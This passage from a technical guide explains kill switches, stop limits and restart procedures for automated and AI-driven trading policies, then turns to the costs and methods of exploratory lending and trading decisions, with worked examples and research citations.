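A *heartbeat* is a signal that a program sends every second or so to show that it is running. The firm needs one from the policy and another from the program that monitors it. If the monitor crashes while the policy keeps running, nothing will calculate the losses that should trigger a stop. Zhang and Li added an on-screen line showing the time since the last check to AllPath, the self-revising trading agent whose stop-losses went unmonitored for days. A gateway can also reject orders whenever the monitor's heartbeat is missing.

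### From one algorithm to a whole exchange

A firm should normally use the narrowest switch that contains the fault, so that unaffected strategies and desks can keep trading. Trading Technologies' *MiFID II Guide for the TT Platform* describes software that lets a risk administrator disable trading for a single account, a single user or everyone in the company.

A narrow stop requires staff to know where the orders are coming from. Knight's staff could not tell quickly, because the account that held the growing position combined trades from several sources. A firm in that situation should stop the whole router and look for the cause afterwards. It can also set the switch to trigger a firm-wide stop automatically if the exchange has not confirmed the narrower one within five seconds.

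A broker can stop a client's orders when the client has not noticed a problem. But the broker sees only the orders that pass through it, so it may unknowingly cut off one side of a hedge whose other side is with another broker. An exchange can exclude a whole firm but knows even less about the firm's intentions. Markets Media reported doubts that an exchange could tell a runaway algorithm from one that had many orders to send.

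### Keeping the switch separate

A switch inside the policy's program may fail along with the program. Knight's order system recorded elsewhere that the 212 orders had been filled, but the router never received this information. A switch that relied on the router's count would have had the same error.

The switch should therefore run as a separate program, preferably on a separate machine, with position records from the broker and its own connection for cancelling orders. The gateway must be able to reject orders even if the policy's program has frozen. If the firm's whole network fails, the last safeguard can be an exchange service that cancels a firm's orders when its connection drops.

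Language-model agents can also be slow to stop because the model takes time to answer. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15 academic trading designs and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. In one design, they measured a decision time of more than four minutes. Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. A false headline that misleads the model could also make any stop the model controls unreliable.

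The people in charge of a kill switch also need some independence from the traders. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, and it expects the control function to have the power to challenge them. If a firm buys an algorithm from a supplier, the contract should let the firm suspend it without the supplier's consent.

A separate kill switch can still be disabled without anyone noticing. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that a configuration setting disabled automatic stop-losses and profit-taking from 13 to 25 August during a move to new infrastructure. A firm should have another program check that the switch is enabled, and the gateway should reject orders if it is not.

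### What to stop and what to sell

A stop can do anything from rejecting the next order to selling the whole position. Each choice suits some faults and makes others worse.

| Action | When it helps | When it makes losses worse |
|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | The policy is sending bad orders | A hedge is half built |
| Cancel waiting orders | The orders have wrong prices or sizes | They include a hedge or a protective stop-loss |
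| Allow only reducing trades | The position is too large | The firm's position records are wrong |
| Sell everything | The firm cannot afford to keep the position | The market is thin or already falling |

Suppose a policy buys a $10 million basket of shares and sells index futures to offset general market movements. If a kill switch stops it after it has bought all the shares but sold only $4 million of futures, the firm is left with a net exposure of $6 million. A 2% fall in the market would then cost the firm $120,000. If the policy had finished, the loss would have been close to zero.

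When a kill switch stops a policy partway through a hedge, allowing only trades that reduce a position may still leave the hedge incomplete. If the gateway applies this rule to each instrument separately, it will block the remaining futures sale because that sale would enlarge the futures position. The gateway should apply the rule to combined exposure instead, so that the firm can complete the hedge by hand or with simple code that doesn't depend on the stopped policy.

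Selling everything is the riskiest automatic action. Wang and Saxena tested it in a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100 a share. They recorded how three language models traded in different situations, then simulated 400 agents, each with 300 shares, that followed those decisions. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below the true value. The researchers then subjected this market to a fake headline, a moderate wave of selling, and a crash like the 2010 crash in American markets.

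Without the agents, the simulated crash lowered the price by 9.2%. Agents based on a DeepSeek model deepened the fall to 17.3%. When a hard limit halted every agent that had lost 3%, the fall returned to 9.2%. But when the same 3% limit made the agents sell, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because the first forced sales pushed other agents past their limits, which forced more sales.

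The market was artificial, and the agents' similar holdings and identical limit made such a chain reaction more likely. One firm selling a small position in a heavily traded share would not cause a collapse. But a firm cannot tell how many others have a limit near its own, so the default should be to halt trading and then reduce the position gradually.

The exceptions are positions that become riskier if the firm does nothing, such as borrowed shares that the lender can demand back. The gateway should never stop the firm from closing these. Similarly, AllPath's value limits for options never block a closing trade.

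### False alarms at three standard deviations

According to Markets Media, early critics of kill switches expected firms to set the limits too high to have any effect. But a limit that is too low will repeatedly stop policies that are working properly.

Suppose a strategy's daily results follow a normal curve around zero, with a standard deviation of $100,000. The firm sets its loss limit at three standard deviations, or $300,000. The chance of a result below that level is 0.00135 a day. With 252 trading days, an end-of-day test will trip falsely

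252 × 0.00135 = 0.34 times a year,

or about once every three years. Across 50 strategies, that makes 17 false stops a year.

Continuous monitoring roughly doubles the number of false stops. If the loss reaches the $300,000 limit at noon and the rest of the day is random, the final loss is equally likely to be larger or smaller than the limit. Days that touch the limit and recover are therefore as common as days that end beyond it. The 50 strategies will have about 34 false stops a year, or slightly fewer if the monitor checks once a minute and misses some brief touches.

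These averages don't depend on whether the strategies are independent, but the timing of the stops does. Independent strategies will stop on scattered days. If all 50 are effectively the same trade, they will stop together about once every three years on the end-of-day test.

Real trading results have *fat tails*, meaning that very large gains and losses are more common than a normal distribution would produce. Student's t distribution is a common model for this, used here with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation as before. The table shows the expected number of false stops a year across 50 strategies with an end-of-day test.

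| Loss limit | Normal curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 17 | 83 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.4 | 30 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.004 | 13 |

Raising the limit from three to five standard deviations almost eliminates false stops under the normal curve but leaves 13 a year under the fat-tailed curve. A firm should therefore base its limits on its own worst days and stress tests instead of the normal curve. It may also decide that some of these stops are useful, since the losses are real even if the policy is working as designed.

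If volatility doubles for a month, the $300,000 limit is only 1.5 standard deviations away, and each strategy has a 6.7% chance of ending the day beyond it. The firm can then expect more than three stops a day across its 50 strategies. It could raise the limit when volatility rises, but its capital has not doubled, so it still needs a fixed outer limit.

A daily loss limit is also slow to catch a fast fault. A faulty policy that loses $60,000 a minute takes five minutes to reach a daily limit of $300,000. If daily profit has a standard deviation of $100,000, the standard deviation over one minute of a 390-minute trading day is about $5,000 ($100,000 divided by the square root of 390). An additional loss limit of $50,000 in any one minute would stop the faulty policy within the first minute, and ordinary trading should rarely reach it.

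Wang and Saxena also measured false alarms. Their automatic halt froze the agents' orders for ten minutes if the price fell within 60 seconds by more than three standard deviations, as measured in a calm market. In an hour with no shock, it froze orders an average of 0.6 times for the DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for agents based on a Gemini model. The Gemini agents often bought after small falls, so their own trades moved the price more.

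Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. Together with the hard limits, the looser threshold still kept the largest price fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents. It was probably the better choice in that market.

### One decision, but not necessarily one button

The main European rules on kill switches are Articles 12 and 14 of RTS 6, which also apply in Britain through *Resilience of Trading Systems*. Article 12 requires a firm to be able, in an emergency, to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at any or all of the exchanges it uses. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one algorithm's orders without affecting the rest.

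A policy can replace cancelled orders a moment later, so Article 14 requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or a whole trading system where appropriate, and an alternative way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The firm must have a written policy for using the kill function and train its staff in these arrangements. A shutdown must not create disorderly trading conditions, which is another reason to avoid selling everything automatically.

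ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm with separate systems for shares, bonds and futures to combine several switches and procedures instead of using one piece of software with one button. However, a single decision by the firm must be able to result in the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them. A firm should meet this test if one risk manager can set off all its switches together, but probably not if five people control the switches and must phone one another first.

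Article 16 requires monitoring systems to generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $12 million every five seconds, so an alert cannot replace an automatic trigger when a fault develops quickly.

The SEC said in its order against Knight that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, although the American market access rule does not mention kill switches by name.

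### Restarting and testing

Before restarting a policy, the firm should find the cause of the stop, reconcile its positions with the broker's records, and account for every cancelled order. The policy should then restart with pilot limits. A timed restart may be acceptable after a sudden market move, but it would repeat the error after a software fault or a mismatch with the broker's records. In AllPath, a large fall in the account's value would bring back human approval until a person reset the control.

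The policy may also behave differently after a pause. Suppose it had 24,000 shares left to buy in 120 minutes, or 200 a minute. After a one-hour stop, it needs to buy 400 a minute to finish on time, and a policy that speeds up near the deadline might buy even faster. The firm should extend the deadline, accept an unfinished order or give the remaining shares to the baseline. It should also mark the pause in the training data, since interruptions can bias what a policy learns.

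Article 14 requires firms to review and test their continuity arrangements every year. ESMA describes it as good practice to consider retesting an algorithm after its kill-switch logic changes. A simple test is to place small orders far from the market price, use the switch, and measure the time until the exchange confirms the last cancellation. The firm should repeat the test with the policy's program frozen, the main network connection down and the usual risk manager away.

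One successful test a year is weak evidence that a kill switch works. By the 3/n rule used earlier for shadow runs, 60 successful tests (one a month for five years) would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5%. Successful automated tests before each trading day would lower that bound to about 1% after a year, but they would show little about how people behave in an emergency.

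### Stopping a lending policy

A lender stops making new offers under the faulty policy, sends applicants to the baseline policy, and honours its existing commitments. Suppose when the lender stops the policy, 120 applicants are waiting for a decision, 80 have offers they have not yet accepted, and 30 have signed agreements but not received the money.

The baseline can decide the 120 applications. In the United States, the lender cannot leave them frozen for long because it must notify applicants within 30 days. The lender should pay out the 30 signed loans unless it finds fraud or another legal reason not to. Whether it can withdraw the 80 open offers depends on their terms and on local law, but honouring them is often affordable. For example, if all 80 applicants accept loans of $4,000 and the fault raises the default rate from 10% to 30%, there will be 16 extra defaults, which would cost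 $38,400 if the lender loses 60% of the principal on each.

For credit cards, the lender should stop the policy from raising limits but normally leave existing limits unchanged. Cutting them all at once could hurt customers who depend on that credit, much as selling everything can hurt a trading firm.

Returning to the baseline works only if the baseline is sound. If the learned policy and the baseline use the same faulty income data, the lender should pause automated decisions and have loan officers check applications by hand. Knight's return to old code shows why the lender should also test the baseline on a few recent applications before relying on it.

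Default losses appear too late to trigger a stop, so a lender needs earlier signs. These include the approval rate, the average loan size, missing data, and the proportion of proposals that the hard limits override. Suppose a lender receives 400 applications a week and normally approves 60%. By chance, the weekly rate would vary with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/400), or about 2.4 percentage points. A stop set three standard deviations above normal would trigger at about 67%. If a fault raised the true approval rate to 70%, the lender would probably find out within a week or two, while the first default would take four months to appear.

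A person can usually check such an alert before the lender stops the policy. But an online lender that pays out loans at night needs an automatic stop for obvious faults, such as a policy that suddenly approves every applicant.

### When many firms stop at once

A stop that protects one firm can hurt the market if many firms stop together, depending on which traders stop. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, halting the agents helped because most of them were selling. But halving the demand from traders who bought after price falls doubled the price drop in the simulated crash from 9.2% to 18.4%, even without any agents. Wang and Saxena did not test kill switches on those buyers, but the result suggests that a crash could deepen if a shock stopped them.

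Exchange pauses may not stop trading agents from driving down a price. In a simulation with the American price bands, a fake headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 8.2% without a pause.

The Bank of England has been using scenarios and simulations to study such risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June 2026, Sarah Breeden said the Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which features of AI agents cause them to act as a herd. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the institutions are also considering whether regulators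 need circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the whole market.

In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that increasingly autonomous AI could add to volatility and to shortages of buyers and sellers (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026), and one of its members, Jonathan Hall, warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). These statements do not include estimates of how likely the problems are.

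Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that monitoring cannot remove the risk of firms sharing an AI model. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and the views are their own. Their argument begins with diversification. Suppose 100 firms each use an agent that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails per day, and ten almost never fail on the same day. If all the agents depend on one model and fail only when it does, the average is still one per day, but all 100 fail together on 1% of days.

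Nagaraj and Lee also consider irreversible harm. If such events occur at a constant rate h, the probability of at least one within T years is 1 − e^(−hT). At a rate of 2% a year, this is about 18% over ten years. They prove that, under their assumptions, no system of monitoring and intervention can change this probability, because it depends only on h and T. They conclude that regulators must limit shared dependence on any one model before a problem occurs.

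The crucial assumption is that intervention always comes too late to prevent the irreversible action. This is true of a single huge order that fills at once, for which a hard limit is the better control. But Knight's trades, which were also irreversible, took place over 45 minutes, and a switch that worked in the first minute would have prevented most of them.

If a faulty update to a shared model reaches many market makers, the market will lose all their quotes at once even if each firm's kill switch works perfectly. A firm can reduce its contribution to this problem by keeping a baseline that does not use the same model or supplier. Market makers can also withdraw in stages, for example by halving the size of their quotes and widening their spreads when losses reach half the limit. Staged withdrawal is safe only if the policy's data and software are sound, since a firm that cannot trust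 its prices has to stop quoting altogether.

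## What exploration costs and what it teaches

To find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, a lender has to approve some of them, and it may lose money on those loans. Hard limits, shadow runs and kill switches restrain a policy but do not provide this information.

### How a wrong cut-off survives

Because of selective labels, a lender that overestimates a group's risk may never discover the mistake. Suppose it makes the $1,000 loans from the earlier examples, which earn $80 if the borrower repays and lose $640 after a default. It therefore approves anyone whose estimated default risk is below about 11%. It estimates the risk of newly self-employed applicants at 15% and rejects them, but their true risk is 8%. Each loan to them would earn an average of $22.40, so if 1,000 of them apply every year, the lender forgoes $22,400 a year.

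Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues call the task of learning only from approved loans the *bank loan problem* (*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, 2021). Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh proved that if a lender estimates applicants' typical scores only from people above its cut-off, its estimates end up too high, and the cut-off can then settle too high as well (*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, 2025).

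A trading policy can get stuck in the same way over patient orders. Suppose the best bid is 49.99 and the best offer is 50.01. Buying at the offer costs 1 cent more than the mid price. Waiting at the bid saves 1 cent if the order fills, but otherwise the policy has to buy later, at an average of 50.03. If f is the fill rate, waiting costs an average of

−1 × f + 3 × (1 − f) = 3 − 4f cents a share.

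This is below 1 cent when f is above 50%. A policy that starts with an estimate of 40% will always buy at the offer, so it will never learn that the real rate is 60%. On a million shares a day, the mistake costs $4,000 a day. Albers and colleagues found in the Bitcoin market that watching other traders' orders is not a reliable substitute.

### Regret

*Regret* is the expected difference between what the best possible policy would have earned and what the actual policy earned. Achab, Clémençon and Garivier (2018), in *Profitable Bandits*, define it for a lender that chooses which categories of applicant to approve. In simplified notation,

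Regret = Σ Δₐ × (applicants refused) + Σ |Δₐ| × (applicants approved),

where Δₐ is the expected profit on a loan in category a. The first sum covers the profitable categories and the second covers the unprofitable ones.

In the example, refusing 1,000 newly self-employed applicants adds $22,400 to regret. Approving 50 people with a 20% default risk, at an average loss of $64 each, adds $3,200. Only the $3,200 appears in the lender's accounts, so exploring can look more expensive than never exploring even when it costs much less.

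A stuck lender's regret grows by the same amount every year. Good exploration slows the growth but can't stop it. Achab and colleagues proved that any strategy that does well across all such problems must, in the long run, approve an unprofitable category at least about (ln T)/d times. T is the number of rounds of lending, and d measures how far the category's repayment rate p is from the break-even rate q:

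d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

As a rough guide, over 10,000 rounds this comes to about 280 loans and a total loss of $18,000 for a category with a 20% default risk. For a category with a 13% risk, it comes to about 5,300 loans and $73,000, although each loan loses only $13.60. Being sure about borrowers who are nearly profitable is expensive, but a wrong decision about them costs little per loan, so a lender can sensibly stop before it is sure.

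### Four ways to choose whom to approve

*Random exploration at a fixed rate*, or ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With K possible actions, the policy chooses the best-looking one with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each of the others with probability ε/K.

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants a month, would normally approve 6,000, and sets ε at 2%. Each month it will approve 40 people it would have refused and refuse 60 it would have approved. The lender learns nothing from those 60 refusals, so it should randomise only among applicants it would otherwise refuse. Any of those applicants can receive one of the 40 loans, including someone almost certain to default. If their average default risk is 30%, the lender loses about $5,400 a month on these loans. Only ε limits this cost, which continues after the lender has learned what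 it needs to know unless someone lowers ε.

*Optimism under uncertainty* gives little-known applicants the benefit of the doubt. In one version that Achab and colleagues analysed, the lender calculates the highest repayment rate that is still plausible for each category:

u = the largest q for which N × d(p̂, q) ≤ ln t + c ln(ln t).

N is the number of loans already made in the category, p̂ is the share of them repaid, t is the current round and c is a small constant. The lender approves everyone in the category if u is at least the break-even rate, here 88.9%.

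Suppose a category repays 85% of its loans. If we ignore the term with c, the lender in round 1,000 would keep approving loans in that category until it had made about 990 of them. A simpler formula, which replaces d(p̂, q) with 2(p̂ − q)², would allow about 2,300. At an average loss of $28 a loan, the formula with d(p̂, q) saves about $36,000.

Only evidence limits the cost of this method, and in lending it arrives slowly. If 100 people in the category apply for one-year loans each month, the lender could make 1,200 loans before it knows how the first month's loans turned out.

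A neural network may have no fixed categories in which to count loans. For this case, Pacchiano and colleagues proposed adding each new applicant to the training data with an invented record of repayment. The lender retrains the model and approves the applicant if the new model predicts repayment. The invented record can change the prediction to repayment if the data contain few similar people who defaulted, but it has little effect if they contain many.

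Among applicants whom the ordinary model rejected, this method was three to five times as likely to approve those who deserved approval as those who didn't. The test was run on benchmark datasets, not in live lending. The method assumes that outcomes are known immediately and that a repaid loan earns as much as a default loses. In the example here, a default costs eight times what a repayment earns, so the lender would need a much stricter threshold.

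*Thompson sampling* draws one plausible description of the world at random and acts as if it were true:

θ̃ ~ P(θ | data), then a = argmax E[r | s, a, θ̃].

P(θ | data) is the probability of each set of model parameters given the evidence so far. If a lender starts with no view about the repayment rate in a loan category, and 17 of 20 loans are repaid, there is about a 20% chance that the true rate is above break-even. The lender therefore approves about 20% of new applicants in that category. If 170 of 200 are repaid, it approves about 4%.

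Most exploratory loans therefore go to people who have a real chance of being profitable. Thompson sampling also works better when results are slow, because the lender would make about 240 loans during the year of waiting instead of 1,200. The lender should make a separate draw for each applicant, because with one draw a day it would approve or refuse everyone in the category that day.

*Bounded exploration*, the method of Yang and colleagues, confines the experiment to a band just below the cut-off. If x is the applicant's score, θ is now the cut-off and LB is the bottom of the band, the lender

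- approves the applicant if x ≥ θ,
- approves with probability ε if LB ≤ x < θ, and
- refuses if x < LB.

The bottom of the band is

LB = F⁻¹(2F(ω) − F(θ)),

where F(x) is the estimated share of bad borrowers who score below x, and ω is a reference point in their distribution. Suppose bad borrowers' scores follow a normal curve around 600 with a standard deviation of 50. A cut-off of 642 is above 80% of them. If ω is the 60th percentile, the band starts at the 40th percentile, a score of 587. Moving ω to the 70th percentile raises the bottom of the band to 613.

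If the lender's estimate of ω is right, as many bad borrowers should fall between LB and ω as between ω and θ. If more of the bad borrowers among the new loans fall between ω and θ, the lender raises its estimate of ω and recalculates the cut-off and the band.

If the 400 applicants in the band have an average default risk of 14%, approving a random 10% of them costs about $830, compared with $5,400 for 40 loans to randomly chosen rejects. Yang and colleagues proved that the band still removes the bias in the estimates, provided that each score distribution has a single peak and only one unknown parameter. In simulations on synthetic data and three real datasets, including one of credit scores, they found that exploration without a floor cost more. However, if the model's scores are badly wrong for a group whose members all fall below the floor, the lender won't find out directly.

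| Method | Who gets an exploratory loan | What limits the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | Anyone the lender would refuse | The rate |
| Optimism | Everyone in a little-known category | Evidence of losses |
| Thompson sampling | Applicants with some chance of being profitable | Evidence of losses |
| Bounded exploration | A random share of those just below the cut-off | The rate and the floor |

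None of these methods includes a ceiling in dollars, which the lender has to add.

### A South African lender approves some of its rejects

The best evidence from real loans is much older than these methods. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) reports an experiment with a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The experiment ran in eight branches from September to November 2004 and covered more than 3,000 first-time applicants.

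Loan officers first divided their rejects into 705 hopeless cases, whom the experiment excluded, and 787 marginal ones. The officers then received computer-generated instructions to approve some of the marginal applicants, with a probability of 50% for those with better credit scores and 25% for the rest. This was in effect bounded exploration, because the officers' judgment determined who was eligible.

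The computer selected 325 people, but only 172 of them received loans. The officers' pay depended partly on repayment, so they had a reason to refuse risky applicants even when the computer had selected them.

| | Marginal rejects | Normally approved |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 172 | 1,405 |
| Repaid in full by May 2005 | 71.5% | 76.4% |
| Average profit, after staff time | $32 | $45 |

The lender risked about $28,000 on the marginal loans and made a profit of about $5,500. The uncertainty range for the $32 average is roughly $17 to $47, so the loans were probably profitable, but the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. Among applicants with low credit scores, those the officers had rejected repaid more often than those they had approved, 75% against 69%. That difference could also be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the officers could tell good low-scoring applicants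 from bad ones.

These results don't transfer easily to cheaper credit. The standard loan lasted four months and charged 11.75% a month on the original amount, so a borrower who took 1,000 rand repaid 1,470. At that price a lender can afford many defaults. In the example with 12% annual interest, a lender with a default rate of 28.5% would lose about $125 per $1,000 loan. The short term also let the lender see the results within months.

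Like the loan officers' exceptions described earlier, the officers' choices among the 325 may bias a model trained on the 172 loans. A lender that repeats the experiment should record every instruction and whether the officer followed it.

Karlan and Zinman also surveyed 626 of the applicants' households 6 to 12 months later. They compared everyone the computer had selected with everyone it hadn't, whether or not they received a loan. Selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. But selected applicants scored somewhat worse on a combined measure of depression and stress. Among applicants who had a credit score two years later, being selected had made no detectable difference to it.

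The experiment therefore seems to have helped borrowers overall, but that does not justify experimenting on applicants in every case, because a lender with longer or larger loans could do more harm before it noticed.

### When varied applicants are enough

Some researchers argue that a lender needs no deliberate exploration if its applicants vary enough. Suppose the chance of repayment depends on income and length of credit history in the same way for everyone:

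P(repay) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × income + β₂ × history)).

The lender can learn β₁ and β₂ from approved applicants, some with high incomes and short histories and others with low incomes and long histories. It can then estimate the risk of someone with a low income and a short history without lending to anyone like that. In simulations published in 2022, Visantavarakul and Kiatsupaibul found that a lender that always chose the applicants it rated best did better than one that used Thompson sampling.

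The same two researchers and a colleague reached a different conclusion in a later simulation. *Ungeneralizable Contextual Logistic Bandit in Credit Scoring* (Manopanjasiri, Visantavarakul and Kiatsupaibul, 2022; June 2024 version) divided borrowers into groups with separate values of β, so lending to one group taught the lender nothing about another. The lender made ten loans at each step to applicants from a changing pool. With two characteristics per borrower, Thompson sampling overtook the lender that never explored after about 100 steps. With ten characteristics, the better of two versions needed about 3,000 steps, or 30,000 loans. With 20, it had almost caught up when the simulation ended.

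The claim that exploration is unnecessary therefore holds when all applicants follow the same pattern of repayment and those approved are varied enough to reveal it. It fails when a group has its own pattern and the lender refuses nearly all of its members. Even then, exploration may not help soon enough to matter. Manopanjasiri and colleagues concede that 3,000 steps may be unrealistic, and their simulated lender saw each result immediately.

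A lender can use its existing loans to partly test whether its model works for groups it has never approved. It can leave one approved group, such as recent graduates, out of the training data and check whether the model still predicts that group's defaults. If the predictions are poor, the lender should not rely on the model for the unapproved groups either.

### Early losses in a simulated card portfolio

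*AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (Bousoulas and Grassitelli, 2025) compared two learning methods at Advanzia Bank on 1,000 simulated customers. The customers were generated from formulas and meant to resemble German cardholders with weak credit records. The policy could keep each customer's credit limit or raise it by up to 40% at a time.

One policy, a Double DQN, used random exploration at a rate that fell from 100% to 5% during training. The other, an actor-critic policy, chose each action with probability

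π(a|s) = e^(zₐ/τ) / Σ e^(z_b/τ),

where zₐ is the action's score and the sum covers all the actions. The "temperature" τ fell from 1 to 0.05. If two actions score 2 and 1, the policy picks the better one 73% of the time at the higher temperature and almost always at the lower one.

| | Double DQN | Actor-critic | Conventional optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month of breaking even | About 8 | About 10 | Not stated |
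| Later monthly profit | €24,000 | €27,000 | €31,000 |
| Profit over 24 months | €349,000 | €312,000 | €458,000 |

The actor-critic policy granted large limits to some risky customers and, by the researchers' estimate, lost about €25,000 more in the early months, but it later earned €3,000 a month more. The paper gives €312,000 for this policy, but the components add up to €321,000, and the conclusion gives more than €380,000 for the best learned policy. With either €312,000 or €321,000, the actor-critic policy would need another 9 to 12 months to catch up.

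The early losses are weak evidence of how much learning would cost a real lender. Default risk peaked at 25% in the fourth month for every policy, so exploration may not have caused all of the losses. Both policies also had 500 training runs in the simulator, and a lender that started learning on live customers without that training could lose much more. Neither policy could lower a limit, so an unsuccessful increase would remain in place.

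### Fairness among people the lender refused

A lender that sees only approved applicants can also misjudge whether it treats groups fairly. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires people who would repay to have the same chance of approval in each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that if the lender checks only the people it approved, the measured difference in approval rates between groups is always zero, since all of them were approved.

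The lender can instead use a model to fill in the missing outcomes, but then the model's errors distort the comparison. For the difference in repayment rates between groups 1 and 0, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured difference = true difference + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀),

where r is the share of the group that the lender refuses and e is the model's average error on those people. Suppose both groups would repay equally often. The lender refuses 30% of group 1 and underestimates their repayment rate by 5 percentage points. It refuses 60% of group 0 and underestimates theirs by 15. The measured difference is −1.5 + 9 = 7.5 points, all of it false.

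Valdrighi and colleagues built a learning method that rewards exploration where it makes the model's predictions more reliable. In partly synthetic test environments, it was about as fair and accurate as a policy that could see every applicant's true outcome. Their formula also suggests that exploratory loans to groups with high refusal rates and uncertain predictions are the most useful for checking fairness.

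Yang and colleagues' method sets a separate cut-off and band for each group. An American lender generally couldn't do this by race, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids treating applicants differently on that basis. The lender could instead use one band for everyone and check afterwards what it had learned about each group from the loans.

### What exploration costs a trading firm

A trading policy can cheaply correct a wrong estimate of its fill rate. If it places 100 patient orders of 100 shares each, a true fill rate of 60% would be about two standard errors above the break-even rate of 50%. If the policy's estimate of 40% were right, the test would cost $40. The lender with the wrong estimate of its default rate would need about 300 loans for the same confidence, and would have to wait about a year for the answer. If its estimate of 15% were right, it would lose $8,400.

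The cost of exploration in trading depends on what the policy tries. A policy that normally waits at the bid pays the *spread* when it buys at the offer instead. In the example, the spread is 2 cents a share, or $20 on 1,000 shares, and the firm can measure it immediately.

Trying a patient order risks a *missed fill*. If the policy has to buy 100 shares later at 50.03 instead of the original offer of 50.01, the miss costs $2. The firm has to charge that $2 to the patient order, not the later purchase, or waiting will look free.

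Larger orders add *market impact*. Suppose buying 800 shares instead of 200 moves the price by 1 cent instead of half a cent. The extra half cent costs $4 on the 800 shares. If the price stays higher while the policy buys another 5,000 shares, the extra half cent costs another $25. A log that scores each child order separately will attribute that $25 to the later orders instead of the 800-share order that caused it.

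Exploration can also give information to other traders. If a policy tests a 500-share order at the start of every minute, others may notice the pattern and buy first. This cost is the hardest to measure because it can't be traced to any single order. Varying the timing and size of the tests makes them harder to recognise.

A firm can account for impact and lost information by randomly assigning whole parent orders to the exploring policy or the baseline and comparing total costs. This can take thousands of parent orders, as calculated earlier for live trials. Randomising child orders is much faster and is good enough for estimating fill rates, at least for orders of the same size. A fill rate learned from 100-share orders is a poor guide to the rate for 5,000-share orders.

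The firm can also confine exploration to actions that look nearly as good as the best, for example those with a predicted cost within half a cent a share of the lowest. This limit matters especially for a broker, because the client whose order it experiments on pays the cost, while later clients get most of the benefit.

### Small staged loans or one large one

Yang and colleagues found that making exploratory loans smaller can reduce their cost but slow the lender's learning, because someone who repays a small loan may still default on a large one.

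*Learning by Doing* (Mendelson and Zhu, 2024) studies how a lender should increase its loans to one borrower. In its theoretical model, the borrower can repay up to a fixed amount each period, but the lender doesn't know that amount. A borrower who owes more than that defaults and leaves. Repayment shows that the borrower could afford the amount owed, so the lender can safely repeat the loan or risk a larger one.

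If x is the largest repayment so far and y is the next one, the lender's best expected profit J satisfies

J(x) = max over y of {−dy + ρ × P(θ ≥ y | θ ≥ x) × [y + J(y)]}.

Here θ is what the borrower can repay, dy is the amount lent, and ρ is the discount factor for money received one period later. The formula compares the money at risk now with the repayment and the value of continuing to lend.

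Suppose the amount a borrower can afford is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and ignore interest. If a lender starts at $500, the borrower has a 50% chance of defaulting, and the expected loss of principal is $250. If the lender offers $250 first and then $500, a quarter of borrowers default on the small loan and another quarter on the large one. The expected loss falls to $187.50, but the lender has to wait one period before making the larger loan.

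Mendelson and Zhu find that when the interest rate is fixed, the lender should keep increasing its loans gradually. When the lender can also choose the rate, one large experiment is sometimes better, after which it keeps lending an amount it knows the borrower can repay. The choice depends on how demand responds to the rate r, which the model expresses as d = 1/(1 + r), so a higher d means a lower rate. The single experiment is best if the percentage rise in acceptances for each 1% rise in d stays constant or grows as d rises. If it shrinks, gradual increases are best.

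In both cases, the lender can earn at most half of what it would earn if it knew every borrower's ability to repay. This limit comes from the model's assumptions, not from lending records. In the main model, each borrower's income stays the same and borrowers default only when they cannot pay. In reality, a lender that rewards every repayment with a larger loan may attract people who plan to repay the small loans and default on the large one.

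The result is still useful for lenders that charge the highest rate the law allows. They cannot raise the rate to compensate for a large first loan, so their position is close to the fixed-rate model, in which it is best to increase loan size gradually.

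## Approving exploration budgets like risk limits

Banks already have a procedure for deciding how much they are willing to lose, who must agree, and what happens when a desk goes over its limit. They can use the same procedure to set a dollar ceiling on exploration.

### How a bank sets a risk limit

The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) defines *risk capacity* as the most risk a bank can take without breaching its capital or liquidity requirements or its obligations to customers and others. *Risk appetite* is how much of that capacity the bank is willing to use to achieve its plans. *Risk limits* divide that appetite among businesses and types of risk.

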